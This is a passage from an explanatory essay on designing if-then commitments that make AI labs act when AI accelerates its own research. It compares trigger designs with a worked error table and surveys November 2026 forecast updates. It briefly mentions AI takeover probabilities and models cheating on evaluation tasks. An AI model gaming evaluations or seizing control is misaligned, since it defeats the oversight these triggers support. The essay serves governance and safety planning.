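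OpenAI wants laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. These reports would at least let outsiders compare companies before one reaches a threshold.

Finally, the trigger should specify what happens when nobody can produce a reliable reading, which becomes more likely as models approach the top of a task suite. If a missing reading counts as "not crossed", a company benefits from poor measurement. Counting it as "crossed" is safer and gives the company a reason to pay for longer tasks, but an evaluator may fail to report simply because it is short of staff. A time limit and a backup measure make this default fairer.

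A complete trigger for the 40-hour example might read as follows. The company will act when any model it has finished training has at least a 10% chance of having a 50% horizon above 40 hours on TH2. A named outside evaluator estimates that chance with cheating scored as success and as failure, uses the higher figure, and publishes the result within 30 days. If the evaluator can't give a reliable estimate, it uses the 80% horizon with a threshold fixed beforehand. If it can't estimate that reliably either, the company acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. To act is to finish the listed security work before training or releasing a stronger model.

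Anthropic's case had no equivalent of the final sentence. The company said that it had crossed its threshold and was evaluating the implications, whereas in Karnofsky's pattern the developer decides on the response before the condition is met.

### One threshold, two stages or several measures

The simplest trigger is tied directly to one open-ended measure. It requires few resources and leaves little to argue about once it is well worded, but any error in the measure becomes an error in the decision.

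In a two-stage design, the open-ended measure determines only when to test for specific dangers, and any change in strategy depends on the results of those tests. Anthropic's fourfold rule worked this way. The first threshold can be low because an unnecessary test is much less disruptive than an unnecessary pause.

A third design combines several measures, such as a time horizon, an index and a company's own success rates. The trigger may fire when all of them reach their thresholds, when a majority do, or when any one does.

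The table compares the designs for 100 imaginary models, ten of them dangerous. A single measure catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. In the two-stage design, the same measure has a lower threshold, so it catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 40% of the harmless ones. The danger-specific test then catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless models that reach it. All errors are independent.

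| Design | Dangerous models caught (of 10) | Harmless models flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Low threshold, then a specific test | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Three measures, all must agree | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Three measures, two must agree | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Three measures, any one is enough | 9.9 | 24.4 |

A two-out-of-three rule looks like the best compromise, because it catches nine of the ten dangerous models with few false alarms, but this depends on the measures' errors being independent. Time horizons and capability indices rely heavily on tasks that software can check, so they can share a blind spot. If all three measures were always wrong about the same models, using them together would be no better than using one. A danger-specific test is more likely to be wrong about different models, because it measures something else.

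Requiring every measure to agree also makes a trigger easy to avoid, since one low reading keeps it from going off. OpenAI groups its November evidence into inputs, process and outputs, which grew at very different rates. Agents' working time grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled, and the index rose only about 17% faster than Epoch's usual pace. A rule that required all the measures to double would not have been triggered, but one that required any single measure to double would have made OpenAI act on how much its staff used agents.

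The two-stage design is the strongest of the three where a good specific test exists, as it does for cyber attack. Its weakness is that the test takes time to build. AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range. If the company in the 40-hour example needs five months to build a test and then six for the security work, it has to begin 11 months before the 40-hour crossing. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have to start when the horizon is about 5 hours, roughly where Claude Opus 4.5 was in November 2025.

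The first stage also misses some dangers, because a model can become much more persuasive, or more useful to a novice in biology, without a longer time horizon. Tests for those dangers should run at fixed intervals, whatever the result on the open-ended measure. Because specific tests have a maximum score, someone has to keep building harder ones.

### Who changed their forecasts in November 2026

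METR's assessment of Anthropic gave forecasters a measurement close to a threshold, but they couldn't see most of the best evidence. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts substantially. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in the project's most aggressive model.

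All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his median was previously about 2030. The group called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

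Their methods gave quite different dates. Extending the trend in staff members' estimates of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and doing the same for research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas, gave July or September 2027. Among runs of their main model that matched METR's speed-up, the median was February 2027. It was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. A company using these forecasts to schedule its preparations would have to choose among dates more than a year apart.

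Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also gave much more urgent warnings, speaking for himself. He sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of an actual takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two figures are compatible because an AI able to overthrow a government might not try.

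METR's report was only part of the reason for his alarm. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also pointed to October's surge of AI results in mathematics and asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He had already warned journalists in October that people would soon struggle to follow large parts of AI development.

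Christiano's proposal challenges the idea of waiting for a trigger. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes him as doubting that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. He also fears that a company that stopped late would have its models or methods stolen. Rob Wiblin's introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) summarises his view as a case for probably slowing down now, until companies have the security and governance to slow down later. This in effect reverses an if-then commitment, because companies would pause work on better algorithms first and resume once they met a condition on security.

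His argument is strong against a trigger with a long detection delay and no prepared response, much like the rate trigger in the illustration, but weaker against a low first threshold that goes off early. A pause also needs a clear condition for ending, which raises many of the same questions about wording and measurement.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports becoming much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. METR's findings suggest that better models add more research labour than he had thought. They provide much less evidence about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would later limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. A trigger set at a doubling of today's pace can therefore justify preparing for automated research,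 but it would not show whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

thezvi thought the updates went in the right direction but worried that some people had come to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why people had needed a few points on Anthropic's index to believe what AI companies had been saying for months. A plan that has no fallback if events take longer than 2027 is as bad, in his view, as one that assumes more time.

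The arguments for a smaller update are mainly about what caused the acceleration and what data are missing. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that much of the acceleration came from faster growth in inputs such as spending but does not settle how large AI's share was. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much" and notes that OpenAI, which published fuller data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. According to The Indian Express, METR itself found that people still controlled Anthropic's research and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant.

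Forecasters can disagree about the odds and still agree on what to do. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing better-than-expert AI before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both still think society needs a workable plan, and the rule for false and missed alarms shows why. At 20%, preparing is the better choice whenever being unprepared would do more than four times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily.
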